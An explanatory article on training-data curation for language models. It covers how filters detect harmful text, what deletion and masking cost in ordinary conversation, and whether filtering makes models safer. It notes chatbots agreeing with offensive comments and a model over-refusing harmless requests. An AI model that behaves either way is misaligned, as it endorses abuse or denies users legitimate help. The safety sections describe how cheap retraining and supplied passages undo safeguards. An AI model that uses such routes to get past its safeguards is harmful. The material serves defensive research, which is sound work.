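# Curating training data to prevent harmful outputs while keeping natural human conversation

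## What is training data curation, and what could it cost?

Training data curation is choosing what a language model learns from, and how strongly it learns from each part. A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), based on the text so far. It learns those probabilities from examples, so the choice of examples strongly influences what it later writes. Developers delete text, give some of it more weight, tag it, exclude parts of it from the learning step, rewrite it, or add more. Reducing harm is one of their many reasons for doing this.

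A harmful completion is a model's continuation or reply that abuses or endangers someone, or helps someone do serious harm. Developers commonly try to prevent these completions by training the model to refuse after it has learned from unfiltered data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that this remedy is weak because the ability stays in the model, and people can recover it with trick prompts or a little retraining. This weakness has led to interest in changing the training data itself.

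Filtering harmful text out of training data may also remove ordinary conversation. Text full of swearing, quarrels and talk of drugs or self-harm contains many exchanges in which people check what someone meant, object, admit confusion and clear up misunderstandings. Whether filters remove such exchanges often enough to change how assistants talk is an empirical question, and other parts of training could produce the same change.

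### Where human talk enters training

Developers train an assistant in stages, and few publish the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released along with the data for each stage.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge text collection. Olmo 3's collection had about 5.9 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most curation by volume has little to do with harm. The Olmo 3 team, for example, started from 252.6 billion documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, documents of unusual length, repetitive text and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

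Much of the web is people talking. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 formats in *Organize the Web*, among them comment sections and discussion forums, question-and-answer forums, user reviews, and transcripts of interviews, court hearings, podcasts and films. Some collections add conversation on purpose. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) includes Stack Exchange questions with their answers and comments, discussions of software problems on GitHub, and the logs of Ubuntu's public chat channels since 2004. An older collection, the Pile, also had film and television subtitles, YouTube captions and emails from the energy company Enron, according to the *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022). These sources mix scripted and real conversation, and during pretraining the model learns to predict every speaker in both.

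Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. All later training is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example conversations that show the replies the developer wants. People write some of these examples, and models write others. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. One of their datasets, LIMA, has about a thousand prompts and replies, most of them from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and the rest written by its makers. Another is fifty times as large, with replies written by an OpenAI model. Chat logs are another source. Ettinger and colleagues took 302,406 of the 2,152,112 fine-tuning prompts for Olmo 3's chat models (about one in seven) from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They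 kept the users' messages but replaced replies from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with new ones from GPT-4.1.

Preference optimisation raises the probability of replies that raters or users prefer, or that a scoring model rates highly. In the classic setup, a person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, so this stage adds human judgement more than human conversation. The Olmo team also replaced much of that judgement with models. For part of the preference data, a large model wrote the "preferred" reply and a very small model wrote the "rejected" one. For another part, a GPT model judged the replies. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model tries out answers and a checker or scoring model rewards the good ones.

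A model built this way gets most of its examples of conversation between two people from pretraining, so the pretraining filters matter more than they would if later stages also supplied such examples.

### Sounding human and cooperating

In an invented forum thread about work, Ana writes, "He's dropped me from Atlas. I'm handing in my notice tomorrow." Her friend Ben answers, "Shit, I'm sorry. I don't think you should quit over it though. Do you mean he took you off the whole project, or just the launch?" Ana says it was just the launch, and they work out what she could say to her manager.

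Ben sounds like a person because he swears, keeps it brief and skips a comma. He also cooperates by acknowledging the news, disagreeing with the plan, and checking what actually happened before giving any more advice. Sounding human and cooperating are separate qualities, though people often confuse them. A chatbot that answers the wrong question in slang, with typos, sounds human but cooperates badly. It can also cooperate in stiff language, for example by asking, "Could you confirm whether this concerns the entire project or solely the launch?"

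Linguists have a vocabulary for the cooperative part. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the people in a conversation share, and a grounding act is a move that builds it. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, who found far fewer grounding acts in language models' replies than in people's, count three kinds:

- A clarifying question clears up something that the other person has already said.
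- An acknowledgement ("I see") signals understanding.
- A follow-up question asks for more about something the speaker has understood.

Clarifying questions and follow-up questions look alike, but Shaikh and colleagues pass on a test for telling them apart, which is to put "O.K." in front. A follow-up question still sounds natural ("O.K. How did your team take it?"), while a clarifying question sounds awkward ("O.K. Do you mean the whole project?").

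One of their examples comes from an English lesson. A student explains that she leads her class, a bit like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" Given the same conversation, GPT-3.5 congratulated the student on the responsibility. Its reply is pleasant and fluent but doesn't ask the teacher's question.

When a misunderstanding occurs, speakers repair it ("No, I meant the other Atlas"). Shaikh and colleagues don't count disagreement among their three acts, but it is also a form of cooperation, because Ben's objection helps Ana.

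Harm is also a separate property. Ben's reply is not a harmful completion, but a recipe for poison is, even if it is courteous and well spelled. A filter that treats "shit" as a sign of harm would still flag Ben's reply. This would be a false positive, which is harmless text that a filter marks as harmful.

### What a developer can do to the exchange

For pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, one formula covers the main operations. Training adjusts the model so as to lower a number, the loss:

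$$L = -\sum_i w_i \sum_t m_{it} \log p(x_{it} \mid x_{i,<t})$$

Here $i$ runs over the training examples (a web page, say, or a chat) and $t$ over the tokens in each one. The term $p(x_{it} \mid x_{i,<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, given the earlier ones. Taking minus the logarithm turns a good prediction into a small penalty and a bad one into a large penalty: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The example weight $w_i$ sets how much the whole example counts. The mask $m_{it}$ sets whether a single token counts, and *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives it in just this form, 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce and 0 for the rest. In plain pretraining both are 1 everywhere. (Preference optimisation has a different loss, which compares replies, though there too the developer chooses the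 examples.)

Deletion sets $w_i$ to 0. If the example is the whole thread, deleting it because of Ben's one word also removes everyone else's posts. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work on data cleaning which found that unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents. The model then does not learn swearing from this thread, but it also does not learn from it to object kindly or to ask before advising. One missing thread among billions of documents makes no difference. The loss would show only if the filter kept removing the same kind of talk, for instance because friends who speak frankly to each other also tend to swear.

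Weighting changes $w_i$ without necessarily setting it to zero. Repeating a document has roughly the same effect as raising its weight, and Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which the lowest-scoring 40% of web text is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. The score comes from a classifier, a small program that sorts text, which they trained to pick out text resembling conversations with chat models and explanatory answers from Reddit. Ben's three sentences are not much like either, so they would probably score low even without a harm filter. At a low weight, the model would learn the same things from them, but less strongly. Quality scores also change the share of whole kinds of text in the training data. Wettig and colleagues compared two popular quality filters and found that one, built to favour text like GPT-4 conversations, kept far more comment sections than the other,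 which rates pages for educational value.

Loss masking sets $m_{it}$ to 0 for chosen tokens but leaves them visible as context. If the developer masks only "Shit", the model still learns the rest of Ben's reply and how to continue after somebody swears. If the mask covers his entire message, the model learns how Ana answers a clarifying question but isn't trained to ask one. Rathi and Radford tried masking on medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge, and compared it with a stricter version that replaces the unwanted tokens with a blank marker. Plain masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the unwanted tokens because it can see them. The blank marker prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

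Labelling leaves both numbers unchanged and adds a tag to the text, such as one that marks it as toxic. In conditional training, the model sees good and bad tags throughout, and when the model is in use, the developer asks for text under the good tag. The model therefore learns all of Ben's reply, but as an example of bad text. It learns nothing from Ben about how to clarify or disagree under the good tag, which is the only tag used to generate replies for users.

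Rewriting replaces the tokens $x_{it}$ themselves, so the result depends on the rewriter. A careful rewrite might read, "I'm sorry to hear that. I don't think you should resign over it. Do you mean the whole project, or only the launch?" This removes the original's manner and keeps all of its cooperation. A careless rewrite might read, "I'm sorry to hear that. Changes at work can be stressful, and it helps to take some time before deciding." This version is also polite, but it drops the question and most of the disagreement. A check for toxic words would pass both.

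Some rewriting keeps the facts in a conversation but removes the conversation itself. In a shorter stage after pretraining, Olmo 3 learned from 5.9 billion tokens of Reddit posts and comments that a GPT model had turned into multiple-choice questions. The purpose was to improve quiz scores, not safety, and in a trial run this data raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 3 points.

A developer can also add examples to the sum, for instance a few thousand Bens who ask the question without swearing.

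### The user's half of a chat

Masking is a regular part of supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes two conventions for chats with several turns. Developers can train on only the assistant's last reply or on all of its replies, and both conventions mask the user's turns. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between invented characters, similarly trains on only the final turn. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish model, also describes masking user instructions. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's training library lists a setting that developers can turn on to train only on assistant messages.

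This is sensible enough, since an assistant should answer users and not imitate them, but it means that the human side of a chat serves only as context. If Ana and Ben's exchange became a fine-tuning example, the model would be trained to produce Ben's question only if Ben were the assistant. In logs of real chats the person is always the user, so when somebody types "no, I meant the other file", the model learns how an assistant responded but isn't trained to say such a thing itself. This doesn't erase what it learned in pretraining, where it trains on both sides of a thread, but fine-tuning adds nothing to it.

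Developers usually mask the user's side completely, but they can instead set $m_{it}$ between 0 and 1. Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in 525 training runs, with separate weights for prompts and replies. Across 15 model-dataset pairings, the usual setting (0 for the prompt, 1 for the reply) never had the best average score, and the best setting beat it by about 6.55% on average. Some of that gain must be luck, because it compares the best of 35 settings with a single one. The five benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and general chat quality, and none of them counts clarifying questions or repairs. So it is still unclear whether learning from the user's side would make an assistant more cooperative or only better at sounding like a user.

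## How does a filter decide that a conversation is harmful?

Before a developer can delete, tag or mask harmful text, a program has to find it. That program may be as simple as a list of swear words or as elaborate as a large language model that compares a whole chat with pages of written rules. Simple detectors use little besides a conversation's vocabulary. Elaborate ones use more of the conversation, but they cost far more to run and still make systematic mistakes.

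### From word lists to written policies

A word list, which checks a document for banned words, needs the least computation of any detector and can run on billions of pages. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that the makers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, threw out every page with even one word from a public list. That rule would have removed Ben's whole thread because of his "Shit, I'm sorry". The makers of another collection, ROOTS, removed only texts with a high ratio of words linked to pornographic spam, which spares a page with a single match. Word lists also ignore meaning. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch", all of them about dogs or other animals.

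Word lists also miss much offensive text. DialoGPT's developers removed threads containing offensive phrases before training the chatbot on 147 million Reddit comment threads. In *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers rated 2,000 of DialoGPT's replies and marked 179 as offensive. GPT-3 produced 389 offensive replies on the same threads, so the filtering may have helped. But only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained a word from a profanity list, compared with 66.47% of the offensive replies by Reddit users.

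A list of blocked sites filters pages by web address alone, which takes one lookup per page. The makers of FineWeb (another web collection) and of Meta's Llama 3 models both used one. Arnett and colleagues note that such lists may work well against pornography but don't directly address other toxic text. A list lets through an abusive thread on an ordinary forum and removes a harmless discussion on a blocked site. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) likewise reports that toxic text remains in most collections after filtering by address and bad words.

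A toxicity classifier learns from rated texts and gives each new text a score. The best known is Google's Perspective API, which will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Classifiers can detect hostility that no single word reveals, but they do badly on text unlike their training examples. When Arnett and colleagues applied a classifier trained on modern web text to old books and newspapers, it tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and was too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

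Chat logs have a similar problem, because users and assistants write differently. *ShareChat* (2025) compares two toxicity detectors on a collection of people's conversations with chatbots from five platforms. Detoxify detected more toxicity than OpenAI's moderation tool in users' messages on four of the five platforms, while OpenAI's tool detected more in the chatbots' replies on four of the five. A developer's choice of detector therefore partly determines whether users' messages or chatbots' replies appear more toxic.

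The most elaborate detectors are language models that take a written policy along with the text. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how such models treat reclaimed slurs, describes Google's ShieldGemma, which computes how likely it is to answer "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether the text breaks the policy. A probability above 0.5 counts as a violation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers two models that also write out their reasoning before giving a label. Developers can change the policy without retraining these models, which accept single messages, replies or full chats.

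This flexibility has limits. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested safety models on posts from the social network Bluesky. A model trained on a fixed list of harms adapted poorly to Bluesky's own rules. Models built to apply any policy they are given found most violations but also flagged too many posts that didn't break the rules.

Language models are also slow. Arnett and colleagues labelled 100,000 texts on one high-end chip in 205 minutes with Llama 3.1, and in 5 minutes with a small classifier called Celadon. At those speeds, the 9.7 billion documents that the Olmo 3 team had left after removing duplicates would take one chip about 38 years with Llama and 11 months with Celadon, if the texts were of similar length. Arnett and colleagues therefore had Llama label a sample, trained Celadon on those labels, and then used Llama only for the texts that Celadon flagged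 as most toxic. They point out that over-sensitivity can arise both when Llama labels the sample and when Celadon learns from those labels.

One such error is over-flagging the word "you", which affects cooperative talk because it is hard to ask somebody what they meant without addressing them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the raters had called non-toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12.1% of those without "you" (or a form of it) and 50.9% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, checked against the others, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. To test whether the word itself was responsible, Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" and changed nothing else. In comments with three such words, as many as Ben's reply has, the rate of false flags fell by 13 points.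 All seven language models they tested over-flagged "you", although Haiku did not do so in conversations between people and chatbots.

### Judging a turn, a reply or a whole conversation

A developer also has to choose how much text the filter judges at a time. It can be as little as a token, as in the masking that Rathi and Radford tried. More often it is a single turn, which is easy to rate but often ambiguous. "Yes, exactly" is harmless by itself but harmful after a remark that some group deserves a beating. A slur is abuse when one person directs it at another, but not when the target quotes it in a complaint to a moderator.

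Baheti and colleagues studied replies like "yes, exactly" that agree with offensive comments. They took 2,000 Reddit threads, added replies by DialoGPT and GPT-3, and asked five crowd workers per thread to mark which comments were offensive and which agreed or disagreed with earlier ones. People agreed in 42% of their replies to offensive comments, compared with 13% of their replies to safe ones. The researchers suspect that people who object mostly don't reply. Both chatbots were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. In a later comparison of four models, Blender, a chatbot fine-tuned on polite conversations, gave the fewest offensive replies but agreed with offensive comments most often, with openings like "I know right?"

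They then trained classifiers to find such replies and scored them by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags). On replies, a classifier that used the whole thread scored 0.67, and one that used only the comment itself scored 0.61. Much of this gain probably comes from the first classifier's familiarity with Reddit through DialoGPT, the model it was built on, rather than from context. Its lead was even larger on opening posts, 0.74 to 0.60, where there is no earlier comment to use.

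Disagreement was hard to detect, with an F1 of 0.32 at best, partly because people object indirectly ("Oh really?"). As a result, when Baheti and colleagues used the classifiers to select training replies from 5 million threads, they found only about 10,000 that were confidently marked as disagreeing, and left those out. DialoGPT, fine-tuned on safe and neutral replies, then gave fewer offensive replies in offensive threads (18.4%, down from 26.0%) and agreed less often (17.2%, down from 21.2%). It didn't disagree less often, but its new training data had no examples of how to object.

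People's judgements of whether a comment is toxic change a lot when they can see what came before it. Yue and Vance report that the original raters of one set of news comments saw each comment alone and called 7.2% of the replies toxic. Other raters also saw the comment being answered, and called 1.2% toxic. Different people did the two ratings, so context may not explain the whole gap. Context can also make a post seem more toxic. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues had GPT-4o write a comment before and after each of several thousand posts about minority groups and women. When raters saw the added comments, they judged some posts about Asian and Jewish people less toxic, and some about Muslims, Black people and women more toxic.

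Detectors don't always use context well, even when they have it. Every existing model that Suvarna and colleagues tested was less accurate on the posts with added comments. OpenAI's moderation tool, for instance, got 61.1% of them right, compared with 63.6% on the full test set. Haiku flagged later replies in a thread more often than the raters did, and the gap widened when Yue and Vance showed it the comment being answered. Private messages are harder still. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) presents a language-model system that beat a standard toxicity classifier but had an F1 of only 0.28 for harassment.

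Recent work judges the conversation as a whole. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, a language model reads dialogues of one to seven turns, labels each dialogue safe or unsafe, and cites the turns that justify an "unsafe" label. A developer could use those citations to mask the bad turns and keep the rest. Other tools read the whole chat but judge only part of it. Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, judges only the last speaker, so *LLaVAShield* (2025) had to run it twice per conversation, once for the user and once for the assistant. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) lists the need for a full transcript as a drawback of some conversation-level detectors. This is a problem for a live chatbot, which has to act before the conversation ends, but not for a training filter, which works on finished logs. There is little evidence on long threads, however.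 *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that researchers had tested language models as detectors almost entirely on sentences.

A common shortcut is to score every turn and drop the conversation if any turn fails. This makes long conversations more likely to be dropped by mistake. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless conversations with 20 turns ($1 - 0.99^{20}$). Sorting out a misunderstanding takes extra turns, so conversations in which people do this are more likely to be lost.

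A developer can also filter by author rather than by conversation, dropping everything by someone whose posts are often flagged. This takes little work, but it removes that person's kind advice along with the abuse.

### Harmful topic or harmful intent

A page of advice for people who self-harm and a page that encourages self-harm use much of the same vocabulary. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter designed to tell such pages apart. It labels each web page as toxic, topical or safe in each of five areas: hate and violence, ideological harm such as health disinformation, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-harm. Toxic pages promote or enable harm, topical pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it (news reports, medical guidance, history), and safe pages are unrelated to it.

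They began by prompting GPT-4o with the classes and asking it whether a page merely discusses harm or promotes it. To test the prompt, two experts labelled 491 web pages by hand. The prompt found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. Perspective's precision was nearly as high (80%), but it found only 51% of the toxic pages. The prompt's performance depended heavily on the model. With Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model, it found only 23% of the toxic pages.

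GPT-4o was too expensive to run on trillions of tokens, so Mendu and colleagues used it to label 3 million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They trained a small model, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 of these pages, after discarding many of the safe ones to balance the classes better. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters (adjustable numbers), takes in up to 1,024 tokens, and labels each of the five areas separately. Its precision was 0.88 and its recall 0.81, for an F1 of 0.85. GPT-4o also labelled the test pages, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. On a separate public set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI, HarmFormer's F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.66 for Perspective.

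HarmFormer's performance varied widely by area, with an F1 of 0.91 for sexual content and only 0.51 for hate and violence. Most of its false positives were what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages, which relay someone's hateful words or acts without endorsing them. Quoting a slur to complain about it in a conversation is the same kind of case, so even a filter designed to recognise intent often misjudges it.

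The distinction matters because topical pages are common. GPT-4o labeled 2.1% of C4 pages as toxic and 6.8% as topical, and in FineWeb the shares were 3.9% and 10.6%. A filter that removed every page on a harmful subject would delete about three harmless pages for each harmful one.

### Thresholds and rare harm

Most detectors give a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which text counts as harmful. The results of this choice are easy to misjudge because harm is rare in most collections. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It removes 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful conversations and 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so about 85% of what it removes is harmless.

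In general, if a share $b$ of the conversations is harmful, and the filter flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the others, the harmless share of its deletions is

$$\frac{(1-b)f}{br + (1-b)f}$$

Raising the threshold lowers both $r$ and $f$. The middle row below shows the filter just described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same filter at other thresholds.

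| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Harmful deleted | Harmless deleted | Harmless share of deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 6,000 | 4,950 | 45% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 85% |
| Low | 97% | 15% | 9,700 | 148,500 | 94% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle deletes about 15 more harmless conversations for each extra harmful one, and lowering it from middle to low deletes about 141.

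The result also depends on how common harm is. In *ShareChat*, the two detectors found a toxic chatbot reply in 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations. If 5% of conversations are harmful, about half of the conversations the middle filter deletes are harmless. In a sample of Yue and Vance's news comments, raters had called 7.5% of the comments toxic. Haiku flagged 65.0% of those and 18.8% of the others, so about 78% of the comments it flagged were non-toxic by the raters' standard.

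The 87% precision of Mendu and colleagues' prompt needs the same correction. Up to a third of their test pages were toxic, and the prompt wrongly flagged roughly 6% of the others. If 4% of pages were toxic, as in Common Crawl, those error rates would give a precision of about 35%. The true figure is probably higher, because their test set has many borderline pages and most of the web is easier to judge.

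The same threshold can also mean different things for different detectors. With a seemingly neutral threshold of 0.5, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, flagged 57% of all comments in Yue and Vance's test. Arnett and colleagues deliberately set lenient thresholds because old public-domain text is scarce and they did not want to lose it. Celadon scores each text from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm, and they treated a text as toxic only when its scores totaled 7 or more. They kept milder cases with a content warning.

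A developer with trillions of tokens can more easily tolerate false positives, since the middle filter still keeps 95% of the harmless conversations. But the errors Yue and Vance measured are not randomly distributed. Among non-toxic news comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain "you", compared with 61% of those six or more replies down, where people are answering each other.

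## Does deleting harmful text before training make a model safer?

Deleting harmful text works better against dangerous knowledge, such as the steps for growing a pathogen, than against harmful dispositions, such as a tendency to insult users or go along with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) offers a speculative explanation for why its deletion succeeded when other teams had disappointing results with toxic text. The paper suggests that a developer can keep a model from learning a precise scientific fact by deleting the small share of documents that teach it, but that abuse takes no precise knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to delete. This explanation fits most of the evidence so far, although deletion can weaken a disposition too.

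### Dangerous knowledge

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document in the pretraining collection, and they deleted those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents for each. The test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to such weapons. At a model size they describe only as "medium", filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the fair measure is how much of the score above chance disappeared:

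$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

At the same threshold, the model did not get significantly worse at prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. This suggests that filtering has few side effects, but it is weaker evidence about dangerous models, because even the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance and had little dangerous knowledge to lose.

The experiment also showed that a detector that does well on test documents can still be a poor filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, had the best F1 (0.96) on test documents the team had generated with a language model. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. When the team added Claude as a second step after the small classifier, the weapons score of the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly instead of falling. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ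 too much from the generated test documents.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, had a larger effect with a cruder filter. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list taken from papers on risky biology. The strong version deleted every flagged document, removing 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a short final stage. A weaker version passed the final stage's flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

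WMDP's biology questions were not a reliable test as written, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. The researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably fall.

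The main advantage of deletion is that it is harder to reverse than safeguards added after pretraining. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo those safeguards. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not restore the filtered models' biology knowledge.

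Overcoming this resistance costs little, though. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that renting the computing power for one such training run would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Deletion therefore protects mainly against people who lack the skill or the text to retrain a model.

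Filtering also offers no protection when the user supplies the missing facts. The filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage that contained the answer, so a model with a search tool could find the facts it lacked. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passage, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

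Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the AI Security Institute, found a similar pattern in models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, because the unfiltered models improved faster. But further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model. The tests did not measure the ability to cause harm.

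None of these experiments measured conversation. O'Brien and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on instructions, and they warn that removing so much text may change behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks miss. Filtering with a list of biology terms probably harms ordinary conversation less than filtering with a list of swear words. It would keep Ana and Ben's thread, though it might remove a forum where patients discuss an infection.

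### A disposition to abuse

Deleting toxic text makes a base model less likely to produce it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of web text, books and other sources. For some models, they removed documents that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. The more they removed, the less toxic text the model generated, but the worse it became at recognising toxic text, even after they fine-tuned it on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text. The models that recognised toxicity best were those for which the researchers had removed the least toxic documents instead.

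This matters for cooperation as well as content moderation, because an assistant that fails to recognize an insult can't object to it or ask what the speaker meant.

Strict filtering also hurt question answering on unrelated subjects. The mildest filter, which removed 2% of the text, left average performance 0.2% above that of the unfiltered model, while the strictest, which removed 39%, left it 2.7% below. Longpre and colleagues note that simply having less text might explain the drop. But their quality filter removed 54% at its strictest and performance still rose by 0.7%, so volume is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is that the harmful-text filter removed material from books, which contained more profanity and sexual content than any other source but also well-edited prose. Models trained without books were worse at answering questions.

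In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on different proportions of clean and toxic text. As expected, more toxic text made the base model more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards. On two standard tests of toxic generation, the models trained on toxic text had a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability once the researchers applied a correction.

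Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents the text it reads as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space. Li and colleagues found that when a model trained on more toxic text, its direction for toxicity was less entangled with the directions for other concepts. This may be because giving a rare concept its own direction does little to improve the model, so training leaves that concept mixed in with more common ones.

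Entanglement matters because of how the correction works. The researchers used methods such as inference-time intervention, which shifts the model's internal state while it writes. Call the state $h$ and the toxicity direction $v$. The corrected state is $h' = h - \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. If another concept has the direction $u$, and both directions have length 1, the strength of that concept becomes

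$$u \cdot h' = u \cdot h - \alpha\,(u \cdot v)$$

The last term is the side effect, which depends on the overlap $u \cdot v$. Suppose, for illustration, that $u$ represents blunt disagreement. If the overlap is 0.5, a shift of 2 against toxicity also reduces disagreement by 1, and the model may stop objecting to bad plans. If the overlap is 0.1, disagreement falls by only 0.2. So a model that has learned to distinguish abuse from bluntness may be easier to make polite without also making it agreeable. Li and colleagues measured toxicity and general ability but not disagreement.

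It is unclear whether this result holds for models with much more than a billion parameters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of text. If 0.1% of that text were toxic, its training data would still include about 24 billion toxic tokens. The model would also have far more capacity to represent toxicity as a separate direction. The toxic text that ordinary filters miss might therefore be enough to give a model of that size the same benefit, without anyone adding more. The experiment also corrected the model by shifting its internal state as it wrote, whereas developers usually make assistants safer by training them on good replies and refusals. The experiment is good evidence that cleaner training text does not always produce a cleaner final model, but it is weak support for adding toxic text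 to a large model's training data.

### Clean early or correct later

Some researchers, such as Rathi and Radford, would remove harmful text early, because later training doesn't remove an ability the model has already learned. Others would keep the text and correct the model afterwards, because a model may need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it. These positions conflict less than they seem, because the best evidence for removing text is about weapons, while the best evidence for correcting the model is about toxicity.

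The second approach depends on the correction staying in place. Li and colleagues' models were more toxic until the researchers corrected them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can apply the correction every time, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it off. But early cleaning may not solve this problem for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models from *Safety Pretraining*, which had filtered out harmful content in general. The filtered models were not consistently harder to retrain for harm than the unfiltered ones, and prompts full of harmful examples still worked on them.

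Large developers commonly use both data filtering and later safety training, but publish little about how much each contributes. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Reflection reports that after safety training, which included reinforcement learning, its Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Much of the remaining 18.5% is probably over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. These figures describe the finished model, so they can't be used to separate the effect of the pretraining data from that of the safety training.

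Deletion also removes text a model could learn from, and this loss may matter more as computation gets cheaper. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether quality filters still help when a developer can train a large model for as long as it keeps improving. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five common filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Small models predicted new text better after training on filtered data, but at 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the whole sample eventually overtook all the others. Adding web pages with their words shuffled also eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model, except at the largest amount added.

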